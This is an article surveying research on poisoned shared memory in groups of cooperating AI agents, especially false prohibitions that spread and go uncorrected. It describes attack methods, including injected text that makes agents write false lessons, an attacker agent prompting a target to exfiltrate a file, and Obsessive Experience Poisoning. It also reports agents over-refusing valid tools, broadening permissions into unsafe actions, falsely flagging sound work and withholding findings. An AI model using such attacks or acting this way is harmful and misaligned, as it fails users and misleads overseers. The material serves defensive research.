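# Poisoning of Shared Lessons and Negative Knowledge in Groups of Cooperating Agents

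## What agents share when they share lessons

Groups of cooperating software agents often keep a shared store of lessons, which are short statements drawn from past work that guide later decisions. An agent here is a program that chooses actions toward a goal, usually a large language model with tools and a memory, but sometimes a much simpler learning algorithm. Many of the lessons are negative claims, for example that a method fails, a source is empty or a tool is unsafe. Poisoning means introducing false or misleading content into what the agents learn from. A false negative claim can lead every agent that reads it to rule out a good option.

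Suppose five agents maintain a company's sales database. One of them runs the bulk-export tool while the server is restarting. The export times out, and the agent writes a note in the shared store that says "Bulk export fails on this database. Copy the rows one at a time." The note is wrong, because bulk export works whenever the server is up. But the other four agents read the note before planning their own exports and copy the rows one at a time, which takes hours instead of minutes. No agent runs bulk export again, so none of them finds out that it works.

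Something similar happened to a single agent at MIT. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen copies of a coding agent on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with text files for memory and no assigned task. They then gave each copy measurable goals, including building the tallest tower it could in an hour. Agent 7 built poorly. Its notes contained the false claim that the Place command could not stack blocks reliably and that throwing them worked better. When the researchers erased every mention of this claim, Agent 7's tower scores rose significantly over five one-hour runs.

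Agent 7 worked alone, so its notes could not mislead other agents. Cloos and colleagues suggest sharing as a remedy, since different agents had recorded different false beliefs and some had recorded none. That seems right if each agent tries Place for itself before the group compares notes, but if twelve new agents read Agent 7's file first, they may never try Place.

### How a lesson reaches another agent

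The language model's weights stay fixed. The agent stores what it learns as text outside the model, and this text has an effect only when a program puts it into the prompt, the input the model reads before producing its next step. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) formalizes this process. An agent receives a task τ and produces a trajectory e, the log of its actions and observations, and an outcome y. A writing step φ turns a set H of logged runs into a lesson, s = φ(H). When a new task arrives, a retrieval step R selects a context C = R(τ, M ∪ S, B), where M holds the old runs, S holds the lessons and B limits how much the agent retrieves. The model then acts on the task and the context, the new run is added to M, and the cycle repeats.

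The writing step is usually one more call to a language model, and it works from little information. In the system described in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the task, the full trajectory and a single label, success or failure. It produces at most three lessons, each with an instruction, a condition for applying it and the identity of the source run. The label does not show which actions caused the outcome, so the model has to guess. *ReasoningBank* (2025), a memory design that distills lessons from both successes and failures, uses a different writing instruction for each.

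Programs commonly retrieve lessons by similarity, comparing the new task with old ones and fetching the lessons attached to the closest matches. Some systems skip the search and put every lesson into the first message. *Sentry* (2026) criticizes both designs for choosing the lessons before the task begins and leaving them in the prompt until it ends, although a warning may matter only at one step. The warning therefore stays in the agent's prompt even when the situation it covers never arises.

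Plain text like this can steer an agent's behavior quite precisely. One of the island agents had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks. When Cloos and colleagues deleted that discovery from its files, its average fell from six five-block towers an hour to two, and its scores on the other three goals did not change.

Sharing a lesson changes only which agents read it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a fleet of agents that read and write one store, and lists four ways this goes wrong: memories leak to agents that should not see them, stale entries spread, contradictions persist, and provenance, the record of who produced a claim and from what evidence, breaks down. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) built a research system at Sakana AI, described in *The Agentic Scientist*, in which parallel workers start each research cycle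 by importing the shared memory and the other workers' conclusions, and end it by publishing their own. A mistaken conclusion can therefore reach the whole group when the next cycle starts.

Other groups have no common notebook or central server. In a gossip protocol, each member repeatedly passes information to a few others, who pass it on in turn until it reaches everyone. The members may be simple algorithms, and the message may be as short as the number identifying the option that currently looks best.

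In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send a central server only the resulting updates, typically changes to a model's parameters. The server combines the updates and sends the result back. A participant that sends a false update can distort what all the others receive, much as the author of a false note can.

### Positive claims, negative claims and prohibitions

A positive claim is a recommendation, such as "this query returns the right table." A negative claim is a claim that something fails, is unsafe, is absent or should not be used. It becomes a prohibition once agents treat it as a rule against an action. A group's negative knowledge is the set of negative claims it keeps.

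False prohibitions last mainly because an agent that believes one does not act, and so gets no evidence either way. If it believes a false recommendation, it acts on it and sees it fail. One of the island agents had recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed on the ground like a block. It corrected this memory only because it later disregarded it and tried anyway, from a greater height, and the placement worked. It then used the rock to step up to the highest point on the island.

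### Who puts false claims into the store

An outside attacker cannot write to the store, but can place text where an agent will read it, on a web page or in an ordinary request, so that the agent itself writes the false lesson. A malicious member belongs to the group and can send any message; papers on distributed computing call such a participant Byzantine. False lessons can also come from honest error. The agent with the failed export was competent, and it reported something that really happened.

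These sources call for different defenses. A password on the store keeps strangers from writing to it directly, but a malicious member has the password. A signature proves who wrote a note but not that the note is correct, so it doesn't stop honest mistakes. With any of these sources, the harm can be delayed. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of persistent memory, points out that an entry written in one ordinary interaction can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. Filtering the current prompt is then too late, because the harmful entry is already in the store.

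*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) isolates one form of honest error, in which a lesson is drawn from bad luck. Each of its 256 synthetic tasks had a more reliable tool (80 to 93% success in the log) and a less reliable one (50 to 70%). In a scripted run, the agent picked the more reliable tool and it failed by chance. A language model then wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run, given both the lesson and the complete log. Across eleven models, the fresh sessions picked the less reliable tool in 11.6% of runs, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

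Some of those choices are defensible. Most of the effect came from tasks where the log included no statement that failures were independent, so a reader could reasonably take a recent failure as a sign of a current fault. The effect was about three quarters smaller where the log included that statement. The readers also had the log to check the lesson against, while an agent that finds the lesson in a shared store without the evidence has less to check it against.

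Lee and colleagues studied errors that arise in ordinary use, when no one has attacked the memory. They collected 355 failures across five memory systems, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judge model traced 52% of the failures to a lesson the agent had followed, and 20% to a lesson that was wrong. These shares are estimates because the judge worked from the agent's written reasoning.

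### Integrity and availability

Security engineers distinguish attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. A poisoned memory damages integrity when it makes an agent do something wrong, such as send a payment to the wrong account. It damages availability when it makes the agent stop doing something right, such as using a working export tool. Negative claims that are false mostly damage availability, and the symptom is over-refusal, in which agents avoid legitimate and useful actions.

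Over-refusal is hard to detect because an export that no agent ran leaves no trace, whereas a wrong payment shows up in the accounts. It is also harder to measure. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. They can count wrong transfers directly, but before counting an abandoned tool as a successful attack, they have to establish that the tool would have worked.

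One message can do both kinds of harm, because a message that prohibits one action often recommends another. In its note, Agent 7 ruled out placing blocks and recommended throwing them. An attacker who wants a team to use a particular service could discredit its competitors and leave the agents to choose that service on their own.

### Why groups share failures at all

Developers let agents share failures as well as successes so that other agents don't repeat them, even though sharing only successes would be the obvious defense against poisoned negative knowledge. Mozilla.ai introduced *cq*, an open-source store of lessons for coding agents, in March 2026 because agents kept running into the same problems independently. An agent queries the store before unfamiliar work and may learn, for instance, that a payment service reports success even when it has rejected a request for exceeding its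 rate limit. Agents also propose new lessons, confirm those that work and flag those that are out of date. Mozilla.ai later added a hosted version, *cq exchange*, so that an agent's knowledge no longer depends on one machine or a self-run server.

Commercial systems have moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews agents' sessions and memory stores for patterns that no single agent can detect, including recurring mistakes. Developers can let it update memory automatically or review the changes first. *MemCo* (2026), a research design, lets agents share which actions failed under which conditions, while the raw episode normally stays with the agent that recorded it. This saves space and protects local detail, but the other agents receive the warning without the event behind it.

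There is decent evidence that agents learn things from failures that they do not learn from successes. On two of their benchmarks, a crafting game and a set of simulated science experiments, Lee and colleagues found that lessons from failed runs helped more than lessons from successful runs, and that using both helped most. The failure lessons also misled agents more often when the agents could not open the runs the lessons came from. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that worked. An agent that had only the lessons followed it and failed, while an agent that could look up the original runs saw that the procedure had worked in one of them, revised the lesson and finished the task.

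### A bank of negative knowledge

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Hanchun Wang, 2026) makes the most direct case for sharing failures. Human scientists get little credit for reporting dead ends, so laboratories rediscover them. Since automated research agents don't need credit to report failures, Wang proposes that a project should spend effort on each failed route only once.

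When an attempt fails, a separate curator agent reads the code, output and notes from the attempt and writes one record. The curator is separate so that it doesn't take on the failed agent's account of how close it came to succeeding. The record contains the attempted route, the observation, a rationale and a recommended alternative. It also has typed fields with fixed vocabularies. The curator must classify the failure as one of implementation, communication or method, and its scope as local, bound to a regime or general. It must also choose whether to retry, change method, narrow the claim or abandon the route. Before its next experiment, a research agent must mark each record as adopted or rejected and justify the decision.

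A language model fills in the scope field by picking one word from a list, and that word determines whether the lesson means "this failed here" or "this fails."

Wang tested the records on 38 tasks that a program can grade, all from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific programming problems. Token counts measure the length of a text in the word fragments that language models process.

| Condition | Tasks passed, of 38 | Pass rate | Memory shown to next attempt | Median total tokens per task |
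|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 12 | 31.6% | none | not reported |
| Fresh retry without memory | 12 | 31.6% | none | not reported |
| Retry with one failure record | 14 | 36.8% | 296 tokens | about 53,000 |
| Three rounds with raw error feedback | 17 | 44.7% | 1,109 tokens | about 56,000 |
| Retry with one record from three failures | 18 | 47.4% | 795 tokens | about 101,000 |

The gains are positive but very small. One record added two solved tasks. Agents given the record distilled from three failures solved one more task than agents given raw feedback, but they had a fourth attempt that the raw-feedback agents did not, and their total cost was nearly twice as high. The short record saves money only if several later attempts reuse it.

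One case shows how a record works. The task was to map one person's brain signals to another's. In three consecutive attempts, the agent trained variants of the same neural network and ran out of time. The agent had seen these as three different ideas. The curator recognized them as one failed approach, diagnosed the processor as the bottleneck, and recommended ordinary linear regression. The next agent followed the advice and passed.

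Wang's other test used a recently introduced pair of coupled equations, in which a current that forms shocks interacts with solitary waves. Agents first built a bank of 58 records, 43 of them negative, and then attempted three new simulation tasks. They solved none without the bank, one with only the positive records, and all three with either the negative records alone or the full bank. Methods that had worked on simpler equations tended to fail on the coupled ones, and the negative records recorded where they failed. With only three tasks and one result per condition, a rerun could easily change the scores.

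Results were mixed when the old bank was tested on a different pair of equations. It raised the score from zero of four tasks to two, but on one of the remaining tasks it led the agent to a family of methods that suited the old equations and was numerically wrong for the new ones. Wang planted no false records, so the experiments don't show how often the requirement to adopt or reject records would catch one.

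### Counting failures, and explaining them

Agents can also share lessons as structured records instead of essays. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of web-search agents with a shared Failure Memory, which is meant to stop one agent from repeating a path that another has exhausted. Each record holds the type of failure, a signature that identifies it within the task, corrective guidance, a count of recurrences and the time of the latest one. The recorded failures include useless queries, inaccessible sources and rejected claims. When a new failure matches an old record, the system raises the count, which strengthens the "do not retry" guidance that agents receive. Reviews of failed runs can also seed the memory for related tasks.

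The system inserts the relevant records before each call to the model. When the prompt grows too long, it trims older interactions but keeps the active constraints, so a prohibition can remain after the history that would explain it is gone. A count of failures is also a weak substitute for an explanation. Ten failures against a website that was down for an hour can look like ten reasons never to return, so the rules for admitting and weighing repeated claims in a store matter a good deal.

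Agents are not good at explaining their own failures. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle in which the player moves screws between holes to free wooden boards. A move that fills the last free hole without releasing a board makes the level unsolvable, and the game gives no warning. The researchers restarted failed levels and gave the agent either no memory of the last attempt, the full history, or a failure summary it had written itself. None of the 126 retries completed a level, and 79% of retries in the main comparison ended in the same dead end as the previous attempt.

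The summaries show why, since in all 24 the agents blamed execution or missing observations, such as a click that did not register. They never mentioned that the holes had run out, and in 15 summaries they directed the next attempt to resume the plan that had just failed. These were single agents in one game, and their error was the opposite of the one in the export note, because they failed to rule out a move they should have avoided. In both cases, though, the record of what the agent tried gave the wrong cause for the outcome. A team that pooled all 24 summaries would still lack the one useful prohibition, against filling the last hole unless the move frees a board.

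## Why a false prohibition is rarely corrected

Agents discover that a recommendation is false when they follow it, but if they obey a false prohibition, they don't try the action that would show it is wrong. A false prohibition therefore tends to last much longer than an equally false recommendation, and it usually does more harm.

Suppose ten agents face 1,000 tasks each, with the same three options for every task. Option A succeeds 80% of the time, option B 60% and option C 30%. A false note in the shared memory recommends C. Each agent tries C 20 times, sees about six successes and gives up on it. Compared with using A, the group loses 10 × 20 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 100 successes. By then each agent has strong evidence against the note, since an option with an 80% success rate would have only about a two-in-a-million chance of doing this badly in 20 tries.

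Now suppose the false note forbids A instead. All ten agents use B, the best option left, and lose 10 × 1,000 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 2,000 successes. That is twenty times the loss from the false recommendation, even though B is a far better substitute for A than C is. After 10,000 tasks, the agents know a lot about B but have no evidence against the ban on A. Their results don't look suspicious either, because B's normal success rate is 60%.

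The factor of twenty depends on the numbers chosen. Losses from the recommendation stop growing once the agents have seen enough failures, while losses from the ban grow with every task. If each agent had only 50 tasks, the two notes would lose the group the same number of successes. Sharing results widens the gap. If one agent tries C 20 times and the others believe its report, the group loses only 10 successes to the recommendation. Sharing doesn't reduce the losses from the ban, because no agent has a result to report about A. The comparison can reverse when a single trial does lasting harm. For example, a false recommendation to run a command that deletes the database is worse than most false bans, however fast the agents learn from it.

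There is some evidence that the imbalance begins when an agent writes the lesson. Nakayashiki's experiment with chance outcomes included both unlucky failures of the more reliable tool and lucky successes of the less reliable one. On the main measure, which subtracts the effect of an irrelevant note, lessons from unlucky failures shifted choices toward the worse tool by 11.2 percentage points, and lessons from lucky successes shifted them by 0.2. In both cases the agents could read the tools' full record, so lucky successes might do more damage in a store that keeps only the lessons.

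### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study how people and organizations learn described this asymmetry long before anyone built language-model agents. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too.

In their explanation, a learner repeats what worked and drops what did not. The learner keeps using an option that looks better than it is, which brings the estimate down, but drops one that looks worse than it is, so that estimate stays too low. This biases the learner against new options and against risky ones, whose results vary enough to produce an early bad run. The bias can arise even if the learner doesn't fear risk or dislike change.

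In a simple example, many agents, each working alone, try a tool that succeeds 80% of the time. Those that fail on the first try abandon it, and the others keep using it until they know the true rate. One agent in five therefore estimates the success rate at 0% and the rest estimate it at 80%, so the average estimate is 64%, even though every agent recorded its results honestly.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that use a disliked option less often but don't abandon it. Suppose an agent makes ten more attempts after a first success but only one more after a first failure. The average estimate is then about 73%, which is still too low, because agents whose first attempt failed collect too few new results to outweigh that failure.

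Sharing changes how these errors are distributed across a group. If ten agents work alone, on average two of them abandon the tool and eight continue. If the first agent writes its result to a shared memory and the others obey it, there is a 20% chance that all ten abandon the tool. The expected number of agents that give up is two in both cases. But when all ten give up, no agent is still using the tool, so none can have a success that could contradict the note.

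In 2007, Jerker Denrell and Gaël Le Mens extended the hot stove effect to people who influence what one another tries. Someone who dislikes a restaurant may go back with a friend who likes it and change their mind. If both dislike it, neither returns. The later paper *Information Sampling, Belief Synchronization, and Collective Illusions* models a group in which people are more likely to try popular options than unpopular ones. Nobody in the model treats popularity as a sign of quality, yet a strong majority tends to form behind one option. If by chance most people come to dislike the best option, they are unlikely to try it again and correct their opinion. The paper proves that such a collective illusion can arise and persist, but doesn't show how often this happens. Agents that obey a shared prohibition are a more extreme case, since they avoid the option altogether.

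Language-model agents can stop choosing a good option even when no false note prohibits it, and training can make this more common. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) examines models trained on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and can learn their average rewards only by trying them. Training lowered the models' regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. But in episodes of 300 rounds, the trained models more often reached a point after which they never chose the best option again. Within an episode, they tended to choose it either almost always or very rarely. A better average score can therefore hide an increase in runs where the agent permanently abandons the best option.

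### When agents find the error anyway

The asymmetry weakens when agents try the forbidden option anyway, for example through deliberate exploration. If each agent in the example ignored the ban on 1% of its tasks, the group would try A 100 times and see about 80 successes. That would be ample evidence against the ban, but some agent would still have to compare it with B's 60% success rate and rewrite the note. Exploration wastes tasks when the prohibition is correct and can be dangerous when the prohibition concerns safety.

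Denrell and March also found that learners return to risky and new options more readily when they adapt slowly, adapt imprecisely or recall their experience unreliably. However, these learners stay longer with options that really are bad. A shared store of text has the opposite effect, because it quickly gives agents word-for-word records of failures they never experienced. Wang's bank of failure records is designed to discourage second attempts. In the search system of Zhang and colleagues, failure records have no field for later successes, so new results can strengthen a warning but not weaken it.

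Circumstances can also force a new trial. Le Mens, Denrell and Kovacs found that a hotel's popularity mainly affected whether its dissatisfied guests came back. Popularity can therefore improve opinions simply by giving the people with the lowest opinions a chance to revise them. Similarly, an agent might return to a forbidden tool because a user insists on it or every alternative is down.

Some agents don't heed the record. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that on a tool-use test, all six small language models became more likely to write a failed call again once the call and its error message were in the transcript. Most of the effect came from the models' tendency to copy text already in front of them. The error message itself slightly increased the repetition on that test, but on a code-repair test it made the models less likely to repeat the failed program. The puzzle-playing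 agents that Zhang and colleagues studied returned to the same dead end at least as often with the full history of the last attempt as without it.

This kind of repetition is a poor substitute for exploration, because the agents repeat one action that failed, and in the puzzle that action really was a mistake. When an agent ignores a false prohibition, it helps the next reader only if it also notices that the option worked and corrects the note.

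### Checking the source instead of trying the option

An agent can also correct a false prohibition by reading the evidence behind it. For this reason, Lee and colleagues recommend keeping failed runs alongside the lessons. But an agent with many lessons has to choose a few to check.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests agents' choices in a scenario where the agent runs marketing for a fictional software company and inherits six one-line memories from earlier agents and analysts. One is a rule against using promotional pricing again, because it brought in new accounts but hurt renewals. The agent may request the source records of two memories. In the critical condition, a newer record has withdrawn the rule, and the archive returns both records together, so one request is enough to find the correction. The agent then learns that a competitor has cut its prices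 a second time, which makes promotional pricing tempting, and chooses among five actions.

The rules in these experiments were outdated, not planted. Each one matched its source when it entered the memory, and there was no attacker.

In the first run, with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, agents requested the source of the prohibition in 20.1% of episodes, compared with the 33% expected from picking two memories at random. When Nakayashiki replaced the prohibition in the same memory with neutral text, agents requested the memory's source in 66.9% of episodes. When the prohibition was out of date, agents followed it in 77.3% of episodes, and in 74.7% both in a repeat with new wording and in a second scenario about choosing a supplier.

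The agents accepted the correction when they saw it. In the first run, all 32 that requested the right source made the decision the current record supported, compared with 2 of the 118 that did not request it. Nakayashiki then kept the budget at two checks but used one to fetch the rule's source. In the table, a decision is correct if it agrees with the current record.

| Run, with the rule out of date | Correct when the agent chose both checks | Correct when one check was redirected | Gain, in percentage points |
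|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing scenario, first run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 | 74.0 |
| Pricing scenario, new wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 | 72.7 |
| Supplier scenario | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 | 61.3 |
| Supplier scenario, corrected text | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 | 73.3 |
| Pricing scenario, conditions interleaved | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 | 80.7 |
| Pricing scenario, ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 | 62.0 |

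The first supplier run had the smallest gain partly because its text contained a mistake. The contract expired in three days but the new supplier needed six weeks to start, so an agent that had read the correction still had a good reason to refuse. When the rule was still in force, redirecting a check changed decisions by at most 3.6 points, so the extra check rarely led agents to abandon valid rules.

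Agents may leave a false prohibition unchecked because they don't plan to do what it forbids. In earlier work, Nakayashiki found that agents concentrate their checks on memories that support the plan they already have. At the time of checking, none of the agents that held the outdated rule planned to use the forbidden action. This suggests that a prohibition removes the action from the plan, and with it the reason to check the prohibition's source. However, the experiments don't isolate the cause, and the models varied a lot. In the first run, Claude Opus 5 never requested the source of the rule, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 76% of episodes. Claude Haiku 4.5 never requested it in that run but always did in the corrected supplier scenario.

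Neglect also depended on how many checks agents could make. They reached the source of the rule in 5.3% of episodes with one check, 17.0% with two, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four. Choosing four of the six possible checks at random would reach it in 67% of episodes, so agents with four checks no longer neglected it. But four checks covered two thirds of the options, and an agent with hundreds of inherited lessons can't check that large a share of them.

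Adding one sentence to the agents' instructions helped nearly as much as a large budget of checks. Nakayashiki built a store with three memories that stated limits, one of them outdated, and told agents to prefer memories that limit one of the possible actions. With two checks, correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. The test favored this instruction, because the outdated memory limited the action that the situation made tempting, and a random pair from the three would include it two times in three. With a single check, agents reached the right source in 43.7% of episodes with the instruction and 0.3% without it. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory made no measurable difference.

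The scenarios' instructions described the inherited memory as "generally reliable," which gave agents some encouragement to trust the store. Nakayashiki also wrote the withdrawals, so the experiments don't show how often real rules go out of date. A planted prohibition could be harder to correct this way, because there may be no newer record that withdraws it and the attacker may also have written the source.

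### Refutations in a group search

Groups need their members to report failures, and the benefit can be large. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models agents that look for a hidden combination of facts, such as the settings that together trigger a software fault. Each agent keeps a list of candidate answers, each a set of assertions. In every round, the agent tests some candidates, receives test results from other agents, deletes the candidates that these results rule out, and adds one assertion to each remaining candidate.

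The value of a shared refutation depends on how many candidates it eliminates. A wrong password guess rules out only that password. But if a test shows that a setting plays no part in the fault, every agent that receives the result can delete all candidates that contain that setting.

The researchers express this as a race between branching and deletion. Let A<sub>t</sub> be the total number of incorrect candidates that N agents hold in round t. Each agent tests m candidates per round and receives results from d other agents, and each surviving candidate branches into b new ones. If q<sub>t</sub> is the probability that one reported result eliminates a given incorrect candidate, then approximately

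A<sub>t+1</sub> ≈ b(1 − mq<sub>t</sub>)<sup>d</sup> (A<sub>t</sub> − mN).

When there are many candidates, their number shrinks if b(1 − mq<sub>t</sub>)<sup>d</sup> is below 1. With b = 2 and mq<sub>t</sub> = 0.1, for example, each agent needs results from at least seven others for the wrong candidates to die out. With fewer, wrong candidates multiply faster than the group can delete them. The "absorbing state" of the title is the solved search, in which only the correct candidate remains.

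A search can also get stuck when valid results rule out every candidate on an agent's short list while most of the possibilities are still unexplored. The agent then has nothing left to test and no new results to send, which slows the others down. Zheng and colleagues point out that an empty list does not prove success, because the correct candidate may be missing too.

In experiments with 40 agents, simple rule-following programs behaved much as the theory predicts. Language models did worse when they could choose what to report, because they often withheld results. When told to work for the team, agents using Qwen3.5-9B disclosed 50% of their positive findings and 36% of their negative ones. In the software-fault task, each agent had to be able to reach about 29 others, up from about 13 with automatic reporting. Agents using GPT-6 Luna disclosed 84% of both kinds of findings, but with more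 reasoning effort they converged on the same promising tests, and the average number of distinct assertions tested in the software-fault task fell from 25.5 to 11.3.

Zheng and colleagues did not plant wrong refutations, and their theory assumes that every test result is correct. The language models could misreport and did so in at most 1.2% of their reports, but the theory does not account for these errors.

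Still, if an agent in the model falsely reported that a correct assertion had failed, every recipient would delete the correct answer along with all the other candidates containing that assertion. In the simplest version of the task, agents never generate a refuted assertion again, so the correct answer would not come back. More communication would then spread the error to more agents, in the same kind of search where sharing failures helps most.

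### When the store holds both a success and a failure

A false prohibition might lose its effect if the store also held a record of the prohibited action succeeding. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested conflicting records in a security setting. Han first gave a target agent's memory either one record of an earlier task of the same type, marked as a success or a failure, or one of each. An attacking agent then asked the target to install a tool that would send the attacker a private file. A breach means the target's language model carried out at least part of the malicious request instead of refusing it.

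Without memory, the breach rate was 40%. A success record raised it to 81.2%, and a failure record lowered it to 6.2%. With both records, the rate was 41.2% when the success came first and 43.8% when the failure came first, so the newer record did not override the older one. Each rate with memory comes from 80 runs of one language model across four configurations. In one configuration the records did not cancel out, and the breach rate was 80% or 90% with both, compared with 55% with neither.

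The failure record helped here because the request was an attack and should have been refused. Han tested the memory records only on malicious requests, so we don't know whether a failure record would suppress a legitimate request as strongly. If it did, and if conflicting records usually cancel out, one recorded success could undo much of the harm of a false prohibition. That success would have to come from an agent that had not read the prohibition or had ignored it.

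## How a real experience becomes an overbroad prohibition

A prohibition can be too broad even when the event behind it really happened. Suppose an agent that manages a company's chat workspace reads a web page with a hidden instruction to add a stranger to a private channel, and obeys it. A later review correctly finds that the agent did harm. The right lesson is to ignore membership requests that come from web pages. If the agent writes "Do not add people to private channels" instead, it will refuse a manager who asks it to add a new colleague.

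Information that was valid where an agent got it can become unsafe when the agent reuses it more widely. This is a central point of *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from experience. A filter that looks for malicious or false text is little help, because the original text may be neither.

### From one episode to a refusal

A real event leads to a wrong refusal in several steps. A judge, often another language model, decides what went wrong. A model turns that judgment into a rule, and the system stores and retrieves the rule like any other lesson. The rule can become too broad when the model writes it, and again when an agent applies it.

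*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) defines the two errors separately. Let H be the original interaction and m the agent's note about it. The set sc(H) contains the situations in which the lesson is justified, and sc(m) contains those the note's wording covers. Overgeneralization in writing means that sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). Overgeneralization in reading means that the agent acts on the note in a situation outside both sets. In the chat example, the rule against adding anyone is a writing error. If the rule mentioned only requests from web pages and the agent still refused the manager, that would be a reading error.

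Their experiments mostly concern permissions, but they show how readily agents drop the limits of a lesson. Users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. A judge model then rated how broad the agents' notes were on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. Narrower notes were only slightly safer on later high-stakes tasks, where notes from the three narrowest levels led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for the broadest notes.

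Another of their experiments produced something closer to a false prohibition. Users described setbacks caused by feedback that had missed errors, and agents wrote notes about this. The agents then reviewed 40 sound arguments. Without the notes, each of the five Claude models claimed to find a flaw in at most 4% of reviews. With the notes, four of the models did so in 46% to 65%. The users had good reason to want errors caught, but the notes led these agents to report errors in correct work.

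Much of the overreach seems to come from writing the experience up as a note. When Liang and colleagues gave two of the models the raw transcript of the coding chore instead of a note, the rate of unsafe actions on single-item tasks was 4 to 20 times lower. On tasks where the agent had to apply a batch of decisions, transcripts could do as much harm as notes, so keeping the original record is only a partial remedy.

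### Correct solutions and imagined disasters

An attacker can exploit this tendency without planting a false rule. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes Obsessive Experience Poisoning, an attack by an ordinary user who can't edit the agent's memory or instructions. The user submits cases with three parts: an unusual task, a solution that is right for that task, and an imagined disaster from using the standard method instead. When the agent later reviews its history, it writes a general rule in favor of the unusual method, and so against the standard one.

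The method m<sub>e</sub> behind the solution has to meet two conditions:

O(t<sub>e</sub>, s<sub>e</sub>) = True

E<sub>t∼D</sub>[S(t, m<sub>e</sub>)] < ε

O is an objective check that the solution is correct. D is the distribution of normal tasks, and S(t, m<sub>e</sub>) is 1 if the method succeeds on task t and 0 if it fails. The second condition therefore requires the method's average success rate on normal tasks to be below a small threshold ε. A reviewer who checks only the submitted case will find nothing wrong with the solution.

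In one medical example, the planted cases described doctors who settled on a routine diagnosis and missed a more dangerous one. The agent wrote a rule to prefer the diagnosis with the worst potential consequences. It then saw a patient whose joint pain pointed to chikungunya, a viral infection that is rarely fatal. The agent recognized that both chikungunya and dengue fit the symptoms, but chose dengue because it kills more often.

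Wang and colleagues planted ten cases for each subject and then tested the agents on 350 grade-school mathematics problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 tool-use requests. LangChain and OpenClaw are software frameworks for running agents. Each cell in the table gives the agent's accuracy with lessons from ordinary experience, then its accuracy after the attack.

| Model and framework | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool use |
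|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple agent | 91.4% → 40.3% | 87.1% → 42.9% | 98.2% → 86.8% |
| GPT-4o, LangChain | 92.9% → 38.6% | 85.7% → 44.9% | 99.1% → 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 98.9% → 28.6% | 93.1% → 69.4% | 100% → 96.5% |

GPT-5.4 lost 70 percentage points in mathematics and less than four in tool use. The tool attack was mainly meant to waste effort. GPT-5.4 still completed nearly all its tool tasks, but its average number of steps rose from 1.3 to 3.1. In one example, an agent that had read about trips ruined by a hurricane and a blizzard checked the weather before booking a flight to an indoor business meeting. This doesn't really satisfy the paper's second condition, since checking the weather is usually unnecessary but harmless.

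The paper suggests that more capable models are more vulnerable because they reflect better and follow their own rules more faithfully. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is weak evidence for this because the two ran in different frameworks. A comparison of model backbones is somewhat stronger evidence. In mathematics, the attack success rate (here, the share of test tasks on which the agent retrieved and applied the planted lesson) was 30.6% for GPT-4o mini and 59.1% for GPT-4o.

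### Is loss aversion the cause?

Wang and colleagues attribute the attack's success largely to loss aversion. On this account, training for safety makes models give great weight to severe harm, so an imagined disaster can outweigh what the model knows about ordinary tasks. They represent the choice of a rule r with a score:

Score(r) = A(r) + λR(r) + ηT(r) − γΩ(r)

A is the support for the rule among the cases under review, R is the weight of the harm the rule is meant to prevent, T is the trust the rule gets from its source, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The other Greek letters set how much each term counts, and the agent is more likely to adopt a rule with a higher score. The formula is a way to organize the explanation, and nobody has measured its terms inside a model.

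The trust term reflects the view that agents question outside claims more than rules they wrote themselves. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a related case in which agents refuted a teammate's false medical advice but deferred to it when they retrieved it from the record of a past collaboration.

The main evidence for loss aversion comes from removing parts of the planted cases. The table shows GPT-4o's attack success rates.

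| Content of the planted cases | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 8.9% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Problem and solution | 14.6% | 10.3% | 17.5% |
| Problem, solution and disaster | 59.1% | 52.0% | 71.9% |

The disaster text matters, but this comparison doesn't show that its severity does, because none of the three conditions used a mild consequence. In the printed travel and medical examples, the disaster text also contains the lesson. The "solution" in the hurricane case is to search for a flight and book it, and only the disaster text mentions checking the weather. Without that text, the agent has no reason to write a rule about weather. A better test would keep the advice the same and vary only the severity of the consequence, so that the traveler who skipped the forecast gets wet in one version and is stranded by a hurricane in the other.

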